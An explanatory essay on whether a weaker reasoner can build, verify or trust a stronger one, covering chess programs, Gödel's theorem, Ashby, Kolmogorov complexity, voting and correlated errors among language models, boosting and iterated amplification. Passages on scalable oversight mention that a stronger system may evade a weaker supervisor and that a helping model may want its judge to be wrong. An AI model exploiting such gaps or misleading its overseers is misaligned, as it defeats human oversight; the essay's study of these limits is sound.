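# Can a weaker reasoner build, verify or trust a stronger one?

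## What the claim says and what "stronger" can mean

People have long held that nothing can make, check or safely rely on something more capable than itself. On this view, a programmer cannot write a program cleverer than the programmer, and a pupil cannot mark the teacher's work. An editor's commentary on a work by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) connects the idea with the Argument from Design for the existence of God, whose proponents treat it as a "self-evident truth" that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Versions of the claim appear in mathematical logic, the theory of computation and artificial intelligence (AI). Some are theorems and others are false, and they are easy to confuse because they have the same everyday wording.

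Chess is the usual counterexample. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by a team at IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. Its builders could not play near that level. A year earlier, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan asked the team whether any of them had beaten the machine, and the programmer Joseph Hoane replied, "Any cheap commercial program can thrash me." Hoane could recall Murray Campbell, the team's best player, beating Deep Blue's predecessor once. In 1950, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* had allowed that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer".

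Logic has a case on the other side. A formal theory is a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check, and it is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out, tells us that no consistent theory containing a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Such a theory is no better placed to vouch for another that proves everything it does and more. (The theorem concerns proofs inside the theory. As the encyclopedia stresses, a mathematician may still establish the theory's consistency by a convincing argument from outside it.)

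The question matters in practice for machines that might improve themselves and for people who supervise AI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can decide exactly what successor to make but must then depend on something much more intelligent than itself. It identifies a consequence of Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, as an obstacle to trusting that successor. Human supervisors are in a similar position. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research on "scalable oversight" as a search for procedures by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one.

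### Building, verifying and trusting

The chess case and the logical case do not conflict, partly because Deep Blue's team *built* a chess machine, whereas Gödel's theorem is about what a theory can *verify*.

Building a stronger system means causing it to exist, which takes less understanding than one might expect. When an IBM publicity manager suggested that the team explain some of Deep Blue's moves, Campbell told Horgan that this was hard because each move came out of a search of about 20 billion moves. The machine printed only the main line of its analysis. Stockfish, a free chess program, ranked second in the world in 2010. In *Interview with Tord Romstad (Norway) Joona Kiiski (Finland) Marco Costalba (Italy)* (2010), Romstad, one of its programmers, calls its outstanding play in endgames "somewhat mysterious even to me". The specialized endgame knowledge that the programmers had put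 in was the sort found in books for beginners.

Verifying means establishing that an answer or a system is correct. The weaker party, called the verifier, decides whether to accept. The stronger party, called the prover, tries to convince the verifier, who does not trust it. A verifier need not be able to produce what it checks. For example, many people can follow, line by line, a proof they would never have found. The checking procedure must be sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is true. To be useful, it must also accept a good share of the correct answers, since a procedure that rejects everything is sound.

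Trusting means acting on a system's output without checking it. During a match, Deep Blue's operators played its moves on the board although none of them could judge those moves reliably. The one decision they kept for themselves was whether to accept a draw. In game five of the 1996 match, they turned down Kasparov's early offer and lost.

A weaker reasoner can trust a stronger one just by acting on its outputs, so the disputed question is whether it can have good grounds for doing so. Verification is one source of such grounds. A reasoner that has verified a whole system may act on its outputs without checking each one. If it checks every output instead, it doesn't need to trust the system. The question is difficult when the outputs are too many or too hard to check and nobody has verified the system.

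### Four senses of "stronger"

Calling one reasoner stronger than another makes little sense without saying in what respect. Four respects matter for the claim, and a system can be ahead in one while level or behind in another.

**Theorems.** One theory is stronger than another if it proves everything the other proves and something more. Robinson arithmetic has seven axioms about counting, addition and multiplication. Adding the principle of induction gives Peano arithmetic, which proves more. ZFC, the standard set theory, proves more still, enough for all ordinary mathematics. A theorem counts as provable even if nobody could write out its proof in a lifetime, so strength in this sense doesn't depend on speed. If an old pocket computer lists the theorems of ZFC while a supercomputer lists those of Peano arithmetic, the pocket computer is running the stronger theory, even though the supercomputer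 prints theorems far faster.

A theory that is stronger in this sense can also prove false statements. If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a statement, then adding the statement as an axiom gives one consistent theory, and adding its negation gives another. Both are stronger than Peano arithmetic, but one of them has a false axiom. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so by this measure it is as strong as a theory can be. A weaker reasoner would therefore want some assurance about a stronger theory before relying on it.

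**Computing power.** A reasoner has more computing power if it can carry out more steps, or use more memory, in the time available. In the theory of computation, the verifier is often limited to a number of steps that grows moderately with the size of the question, while the prover has no limit. Two programs that search for proofs in Peano arithmetic can eventually prove the same theorems, even if one has more computing power because it runs on a computer a thousand times faster.

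A given program usually performs better with more computing power. Romstad noticed that the endgame, a great strength of Stockfish on ordinary computers, seemed to be its weakest phase on an iPhone, where it searched very slowly. Power is much less closely related to performance when comparing different programs. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires while running on a mobile phone, playing at a level at least comparable to Deep Blue's. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

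**Information.** One reasoner may be stronger simply because it has access to facts the other lacks. A clerk who has read a sealed file knows more about its contents than a brilliant detective who hasn't, and the detective can't work out every word by reasoning. The clerk may still be much worse at seeing what the file implies.

Chess has a less clear-cut example in the endgame table, a database of the best play for positions with only a few pieces left. In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005), Deep Blue's chief designer recalls an experiment by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs. Thompson gave a grandmaster a position that the database listed as a win within 50 moves, and had the machine defend. The grandmaster could not finish the game in time, because the machine always played the longest defence. The same table is useless in the opening, which the grandmaster would play without trouble.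 The example is less clear-cut than the sealed file because the table only stores the results of a computation, so anyone with enough computing power could rebuild it, while nobody could rebuild the file that way.

The last and most ordinary sense is **performance**, which means doing better at a stated task under stated conditions. Deep Blue was far stronger than Hoane at chess but far weaker at writing chess programs. Hsu described the machine to Spicer as something that does one computation well in a very limited domain. Sentences like "the program is smarter than its programmer" tend to hide the fact that strength depends on the task, because they don't name one.

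### What exactly the claim covers

Even after the verb (build, verify or trust) and the sense of "stronger" are settled, four further choices determine how sweeping the claim is.

One distinction is whether the claim covers every possible system or only a system designed to be checked. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the broader claim. It argues that a supervisor must be fully general to verify the full behaviour of a fully general system, and that a supervisor of a strictly weaker class can inspect only a bounded fragment of that behaviour, which leaves the system room to evade it. "Fully general" here means Turing-complete, or able to carry out any computation given enough memory. A laptop is as general as a supercomputer by that standard, so the requirement does not concern speed, information or skill.

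The argument also deals with systems in general, whereas an engineer can often choose which system to build. An engineer might write a program alongside a proof that it meets its specification, and refuse to run any program that lacks such a proof. An impossibility result about systems in general does not rule this out. But the engineer's success would do little to help someone who has to assess a system that another party built without planning for it to be checked.

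The claim may also be about one answer or about the whole system that produces answers. In ZFC, for example, a simple program can check a single proof by testing whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Establishing that ZFC never proves a contradiction, however, means ruling one out across infinitely many proofs, and Gödel's theorem restricts this second kind of task.

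Recent work on AI supervision divides in a similar way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that in everyday use the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The argument about fully general systems concerns everything a system might ever do, so someone could accept it and still think a person can check a particular answer.

Versions of the claim also differ in their standard of proof, with some requiring certainty and others only high probability. Chess programmers work with probability. Romstad said the Stockfish team mostly did not watch its test games and looked only at the results and statistics. A large number of games can give very good evidence that a new version plays better than the old one, without showing that any particular move is right.

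"High probability" can mean two things, and the difference matters a great deal when the stronger party might be trying to deceive. Sometimes the probability comes from the verifier's own random choices, as when an examiner picks which pages to inspect after the candidate has handed in the work. If the procedure is well designed, a wrong answer is unlikely to pass, however cleverly the prover chose it. In other cases the probability is a success rate over a sample of situations, and it applies only to situations like those in the sample. Hsu gave Spicer an example of what a sample can miss. Shortly before a match with Kasparov, the team raised the importance Deep Blue gave to king safety so far that the scores hit a ceiling, and the machine could no longer distinguish a very bad position from an extremely bad one. The fault affected its play in the first game.

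Finally, the weaker reasoner may work alone or with help. The help can be a certificate, which is extra material that makes an answer easy to check, as a written proof does for a theorem. It can also be a conversation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and responds to a weaker judge's questions, from debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before the judge. In all these cases the help comes from the stronger reasoner, which may prefer that the weaker one get the answer wrong. A claim about verifiers with help therefore has to specify whether it assumes the helper is honest.

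Builders can have help as well. Deep Blue's team had the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who played against the machine daily before the 1997 match and supplied many of the ideas it used to evaluate positions. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) argues that, under idealized assumptions, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot create a more intelligent one "without outside help".

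Alexander measures intelligence by a certain kind of mathematical knowledge, which is close to strength in theorems, and allows that the child may be faster than its parent and better at solving problems. The result also requires the parent to know the child's code and to know that everything the child knows is true, so it is about building and verifying together. It does not apply to two parents that each write part of the program and keep that part secret from the other. Nor does it apply to a lone builder who cannot tell whether the new system's conclusions are true, as was the case for most people who have written a strong chess program.

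## Can a maker build something better than itself?

Deep Blue's programmers built a machine that played chess better than they did, so for at least one task the answer is yes. But a counterexample only shows that an argument fails somewhere, and this one has come back in more exact forms that chess doesn't obviously refute. Its plainest form has two premises:

1. An effect cannot exceed its cause.
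2. A machine does only what its designer tells it to do, so the designer is the cause of whatever it does.

It would follow that no machine can outdo its designer.

### Causes and effects

The best-known statement of the first premise is in René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641), which holds that a total cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. Descartes used this principle to argue that God exists, because he had an idea of an infinite being and thought nothing finite could be its source. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he gave an example closer to the present subject. If someone has the idea of a very intricate machine, we may ask where the intricacy came from. It might have come from a machine the person had seen or from the person's own great ingenuity.

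Someone can accept the principle without accepting the conclusion about machines. For Descartes, how much "reality" something has depends on what sort of thing it is. A substance has more than a property, and an infinite substance has more than a finite one. Skill at chess isn't on that scale. The principle also concerns the *total* cause, and the designer is only part of the total cause of what a machine does. The rules of the game and the games the machine has played are also part of it.

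The premise is still intuitive. *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, a Technium essay about making minds greater than our own, raises the question of where the extra intelligence would come from, since it surely can't come from "our relative dumbness". Its counterexample is evolution, which produced human minds through a very simple process, the survival of some creatures and the death of others.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann tried to work out when a product must be simpler than its maker. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, but living things produce others as complicated as themselves and descend from simpler ancestors. Von Neumann described a machine that could do the same. One part builds whatever a coded description specifies, another copies the description, and a controller puts the copy into the newly built machine. Given a description of the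 whole machine, it makes a duplicate that can also reproduce. If the description includes an extra device, the new machine has a working device that its parent lacked. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

He admitted that his notion of complexity was vague, and a more complicated machine need not be more intelligent. *The Paradox of Up-Creation* supposes that minds have a threshold too, and that a frog's mind is clearly below it. It points out that people only assume their own minds are above it.

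### Doing only what it is told

The second premise goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) made the stricter claim that the programmer must tell a computer "not merely what to do, but how".

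One of Turing's replies to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) was that she could judge only by the evidence of her day. With enough storage and speed, the Analytical Engine could have imitated any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have too.

Turing also considered the objection that a machine can never surprise anyone. Machines surprised him "with great frequency", he wrote, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought his critics assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. That is false even for short programs. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Programmers may therefore have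 ordered everything a program does, in Lovelace's sense, and still be unable to predict what it will do.

Turing also doubted that people would have to write down everything a clever machine needed. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would take about fifty years to write a machine that could pass for human in typed conversation. He thought it would be quicker to write something like a child's mind and educate it. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below the critical size, in which the disturbance from each incoming neutron dies away. An idea presented to such a mind leads, on average, to less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, one idea sets off a whole theory, and Turing asked whether a machine could be like that. He did not claim to have shown that it could, and called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief".

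By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers (draughts) program that improved with practice. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described how such programs work in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The programmer supplies a list of factors, such as the number and mobility of the pieces. From time to time, the machine stops playing and calculates which weighting of those factors best matches the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, checkers programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. Wiener took this as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it.

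Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* later that year, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces with cuts. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. Wiener was writing about performance and control, and he feared that people would understand what a fast machine was doing only when it was too late to intervene. Both could be right about the checkers program, because Samuel told it to look for weightings that win without knowing which weightings those were.

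### Ashby's argument from selection

Ashby based a general argument on this difference between specifying a result and specifying how to get it. Ashby's *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952) raised the question for chess, and *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) extended it to any problem beyond human ability.

Ashby began by arguing that producing answers is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could have been any of 50, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the right one. Ashby calculated that if we read a gas molecule's turns to left and right as binary digits, the molecules in each cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write it, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2. Learning mathematics makes the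 child stop writing the false versions. Ashby therefore saw intelligence as mainly a power of appropriate selection.

Ashby argued by analogy that a designer could build a machine that selects better than the designer does. He imagined a critic objecting that the machine can select only what its designer made it select. Medieval engineers knew that no lever or pulley gives out more work than someone puts in, and they might have concluded that no machine could ever amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns, but burning the coal releases much more energy than lifting it takes.

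Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates out the stones. Ashby measured another case in bits. A man who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and decides on Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then selects the same plumber by finding Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits because the set is much larger.

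To make this automatic, Ashby connected the system he wanted to change to a second system that can come to rest only when the first meets a stated condition. Until then, the second system keeps disturbing the first, if necessary with random noise. He had built such a machine, the Homeostat, whose condition was that four needles stay stable at their central positions. When someone upset its internal connections, it tried new settings from a store of about 300,000, which he had filled from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled. Ashby had not foreseen which settings would work, but he had given the machine a way to recognise when it had found one.

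In *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff describes the general pattern as one system that generates options and another that selects among them by an external criterion. Krippendorff adds that a computer can be no better than its designer if the programmer simply lists all the "good" chess moves. So the second premise is true of programs that only follow such a list, but misleading about other programs.

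Blind trial and error would usually take too long. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. Testing every combination would take vastly longer than the age of the universe, even for a computer that tested a million every microsecond. But if each component can be judged separately, only 100,000 tests are needed, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Real problems fall somewhere in between. Ashby thought that social and economic problems, which he most wanted to solve, often break into nearly separate parts, though he conceded that nobody had properly investigated this.

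The argument requires a designer who can recognise a good outcome, or at least build something that can. The resulting machine is better only by the criterion it uses. Ashby's example of a criterion was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Many societies that nobody would want to live in could meet it. Wiener made the same point with a machine that runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, leaving the owner bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy.

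### Where the information comes from

Amplified selection still requires information. Ashby imagined one person choosing an object from a set of N while another calls out "reject" or "accept". The quickest method halves the set with each call, so finding the right object takes about log₂ N calls. A selector who gets less information than that has to guess the rest. In the plumber example, the man supplied one bit and the directory supplied the rest.

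The first premise is still partly true, since selecting better than chance requires information, and that information must come from somewhere. But it need not come from the designer. The editors' introduction to Ashby's papers concludes that the true designer of a machine that learns from experience is the person together with the environment that gives the machine information. Samuel's program got information from the games it played, much as evolution gets it from which creatures die.

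DeepMind's AlphaZero is a harder case. It used no human games. It started with the rules and a learning procedure, played against itself, and became stronger than any human player. It had no environment in Ashby's sense and was just a computer program following a short list of instructions. Any random numbers it needed could have come from another fixed rule. This leaves the question of where the information came from.

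### The argument in bits

Kolmogorov complexity gives this question an exact form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the sequence can print it is below one in a million.

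Suppose that a program p runs for t steps with no input, and call whatever it has written by then x. Another way to produce x is to store p and the number t, with a fixed instruction to run p for t steps and print the result. Storing p takes K(p) bits. Storing a whole number t, in a form that shows where the number ends, takes at most about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + 1 bits. Therefore

K(x) ≤ K(p) + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + c,

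where c is a constant that does not depend on p or t. The time terms grow extremely slowly. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second for a century would add about 105 bits, roughly the storage for thirteen letters of text.

This is a theorem, and it applies to every closed deterministic system. But the length of something's shortest description is a poor guide to its ability. Chess is a finite game, so a program could play it perfectly by following every line of play to the end and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. A competent programmer could write that program in a few pages. A table of its moves in every position would be too large for any computer to store, but the table's complexity is low because the short program generates it. The program is simpler than Deep Blue and would never lose to it given enough time, though in practice it could not finish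 its first move. A sequence of a million coin tosses is much more complex than the program but is no use for playing chess.

The bound does restrict strength in information, as in the example of the clerk and the sealed file. Suppose the file contains the results of a thousand coin tosses. A short program can print every possible sequence of a thousand tosses, and one of them will match the file, just as some of Ashby's molecules match the equation. But to print only the matching sequence, a short program would almost certainly need about a thousand bits of information from outside.

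### Predictors that have to be complex

The bound also limits one kind of performance, prediction. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short program could learn to predict every simple pattern. He considered infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and always guesses the next one. It *learns to predict* a sequence if every guess is right from some point on. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

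His main theorem is about predictors that learn *every* sequence of complexity at most n. There is a constant c such that, for every n, any such predictor p has

K(p) > n − c.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p always gets wrong, by making each digit the opposite of the one p predicts. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than p, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so p must have complexity of at least about n. Legg also showed that a predictor with only slightly more than n bits is enough to learn all those sequences.

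Combined with the bound on closed programs, the theorem proves a version of the old claim. A closed program b that runs for t steps can output a predictor that learns everything up to complexity n only if n is at most about K(b) + log₂ t. A builder without outside information therefore can't get much beyond its own complexity on this one measure.

The measure is very demanding, though, because it requires success on every simple sequence without exception. A predictor can easily succeed on some sequences far more complex than itself. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in zeros for ever, however complicated its beginning. And the sequences that force predictors to be complex take extraordinarily long to generate. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps up to the nth digit, for all large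 n. Slower sequences are practically impossible to compute. (The predictor is hopelessly slow as well, since before guessing the next digit it runs every program up to a certain length.)

Legg's other theorem, which is related to Gödel's, limits our ability to prove that a predictor has this power. For any consistent formal theory that can express statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity at most n", there is a number m such that the theory can't prove any true statement of that form about any predictor p when n is above m.

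To see why, suppose a program goes through the theory's proofs one by one until it finds a proof that some predictor has the power for a given n, and then prints that predictor. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to specify n, so any predictor it prints can be described in about that many bits. But the first theorem requires a predictor with that power to have at least about n bits. When n is large, that is far more, so the search can't succeed. Legg put m at about 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and programming language.

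Legg took this to mean that mathematics cannot be used to find the most powerful predictors. Someone could still build one. For each n, his construction needs a single number, the count of programs of at most n bits that generate infinite sequences. Anyone could write out a candidate predictor for each possible count, and the one with the correct count would work, but for n above m the theory could not prove which one it was. The theorem does not rule out proofs that a predictor has more modest powers, and Legg gives such a proof for his short predictor of the faster sequences.

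### Information for a learner with limited time

By Kolmogorov's measure, AlphaZero's trained network contains little more information than the short program that produced it. That seems wrong for a network that fills megabytes and plays superb chess. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) attributes the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out everything about chess from its rules. Turing had criticized much the same assumption in people who thought that machines could not surprise them.

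Their alternative, *epiplexity* (short for epistemic complexity), measures what an observer with limited time can learn from data. Let X be the data and T the time limit. Consider all programs P that can, within the limit, calculate the probability of any possible data and generate samples. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

|P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of further bits needed to record the data, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of X and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*. Roughly speaking, epiplexity is the structure the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random.

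Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, whereas a strictly alternating sequence has little of either. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the seed and the generator reproduce it, but Finzi and colleagues prove that it has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for observers limited to a moderate number of steps. So a deterministic computation can create a lot of apparent information, but in this case almost none of it is useful to a learner.

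They looked for a more useful kind of structure in cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained neural networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps under each of three equally short rules. Rule 15 was so regular that the networks learned to predict it almost immediately. The networks made no progress on rule 30, but on rule 54 they improved slowly for as long as training continued. Only rule 54 gave high estimated epiplexity.

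A learner can even acquire a skill that the source of its data doesn't have. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which predicting the culprit's name in a murder mystery requires working out who did it from the evidence, though the author may simply have chosen the murderer first. In Finzi and colleagues' own experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the odds that one symbol would follow another. A network that saw only part of the table learned to infer the missing odds from the sequence, which the program never did because it had the whole table.

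More computing power can also make structure disappear. In a further test with rule 54, networks with modest computing power learned more patterns as that power increased. Beyond a certain point, writing out the intermediate rows and applying the simple rule repeatedly worked better, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. Chess strategy is probably similar, in that it is worth learning because nobody can run the exhaustive search.

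This resolves the apparent contradiction over self-play and synthetic data. The Kolmogorov bound is correct, but it ignores the computation needed to work out consequences, and a real learner can gain a lot from computation that someone else has already done. In *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a simulated market crisis can teach a model that sees only the simulated prices, but the epiplexity can collapse if the model also has the simulator's code. That should depend on whether the model has time to run the code, since AlphaZero had the rules of chess and still had plenty to learn.

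The theory is less complete than the experiments might suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow, and their proof relies on a standard but unproved assumption from cryptography. They think a short generating program probably puts no fixed limit on how much structure its output can contain, but they have not proved this.

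High epiplexity does not guarantee useful knowledge. In one experiment, chess games with the final position placed before the moves had higher epiplexity than games in the usual order. Networks trained on them were better at judging who stood better in a position, but no better at chess puzzles. A market model may likewise learn a lot about simulated crises that don't resemble real ones. In chess, at least, the rules settle who has won. Many self-play loops for language models stall or get worse after a few rounds. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lasting improvement needs information from outside the loop.

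## Amplification: combining weak reasoners into a stronger one

Amplification means raising ability by combining many calls to a weaker reasoner, and the simplest method is a vote. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that under such conditions the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Voting combines the little information each person has, without making any individual more accurate.

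If all 101 people make exactly the same errors, however, the majority is right 60% of the time, like any one of them. Even a modest overlap does a lot of damage. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a model in which a voter's error depends partly on something that affects everyone, such as how misleading the question is, and partly on private luck. Let ρ be the share of the variation that is common to all, and let e be each voter's error rate, which is below one half. With an unlimited number of voters, the majority's error rate is

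Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 60% of the time, a common share of one tenth limits the majority to about 79%, and a common share of one half limits it to 64%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence are in tension. Good evidence makes voters competent, but voters who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistake when it misleads them.

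### Polling language models

Language models are cheap to poll, and researchers have measured how far their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes,

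n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. More judges of the same kind could never bring it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, since people disagreed about these sentences too, but Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

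A vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. However, a majority's error rate is never more than twice the average voter's, because at least half the voters are wrong whenever the majority is wrong, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes.

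Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on the same claim 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 4.2% if the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 3.3% if it is 0.26. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier that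 share rose slightly. Using more accurate models doesn't solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors.

Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a method that picks one of the models' answers will be wrong whenever all the models are wrong. Chen tested 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. To solve such problems, a method has to produce answers that none of the models would have given alone.

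### Boosting

Boosting makes each new voter concentrate on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and it doesn't need the voters to be independent. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), Robert Schapire proved that anyone with a method for learning rules that do slightly better than guessing can turn it into a method for learning rules as accurate as they like. The basic construction learns three rules: one from ordinary examples, another from a mixture of examples on which the first rule is right exactly half the time, and a third from examples on which the first two disagree. If each has an error rate of at most ε on its own examples, their majority errs at most 3ε² − 2ε³ of the time, the same as for three independent voters with error rate ε. For ε = 0.4 that is 35.2%, and repeating the construction lowers it further.

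AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, is simpler. It starts with a set of correctly labelled examples, all with equal weight, and repeats two steps:

1. The weak learner finds a rule that does better than guessing on the weighted examples.
2. The algorithm raises the weight of the examples that the rule got wrong and lowers the weight of the others, until the rule scores exactly 50%.

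After T rounds all the rules vote, and more accurate rules count for more. The weak-learning condition is that, for some fixed γ above zero, the learner can always find a rule with a weighted error of at most ½ − γ, whatever the weights are. The final vote then gets at most a fraction

exp(−2γ²T)

of the training examples wrong. If γ = 0.1, each rule need only be right 60% of the time. After 250 rounds the bound is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. On a set of up to 148 examples that means no errors at all, because even one would be a larger share.

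The bound covers only the training examples. Accuracy on new ones also depends on how many training examples there were and how simple the rules are. The weak-learning condition is stronger than it looks, because the learner must beat guessing even when nearly all the weight is on the hardest cases. AdaBoost also cannot run without true labels supplied from outside, because its second step requires knowing which answers were wrong.

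### Iterated amplification

For many important questions nobody has the labels. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method for tasks that a person can neither do nor judge unaided, such as designing a transit system. They called it iterated amplification, and it works as follows:

1. A person takes a question and splits it into smaller questions.
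2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that final answer directly, without the splitting.
5. The improved model takes over the job of answering smaller questions, and the loop repeats.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions easy enough to manage alone. Once the model has learned those, the person can use its help with slightly harder ones.

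In one test task, the model had to say where an item would be after the same shuffle of up to 64 items was repeated many times. To find its position after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, then where an item starting from that position would be after another 20. Whoever splits the question needs to know only this halving rule, how to add one shuffle when the number is odd, and how to look up the result of a single shuffle.

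*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a model M, so the loop trains M to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation were perfect and the loop ran forever, M would ideally give the same answers as a person with access to M, or M = Amp(M). Christiano named this limit HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. If everyone asks ten questions and there are six levels below the top, the tree contains 1,111,111 people, each doing a short piece of work. In theory, ideal participants in the tree could solve any problem that needs only a moderate amount of computer memory, including many that would take one person longer than a lifetime.

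DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, learned in a similar loop. For each position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search of 1,600 simulated continuations amplified the network by using its suggestions to find better moves. Training then distilled the results into the network by adjusting it to suggest the moves the search had preferred and to predict who won the games. The improved network made the next search stronger.

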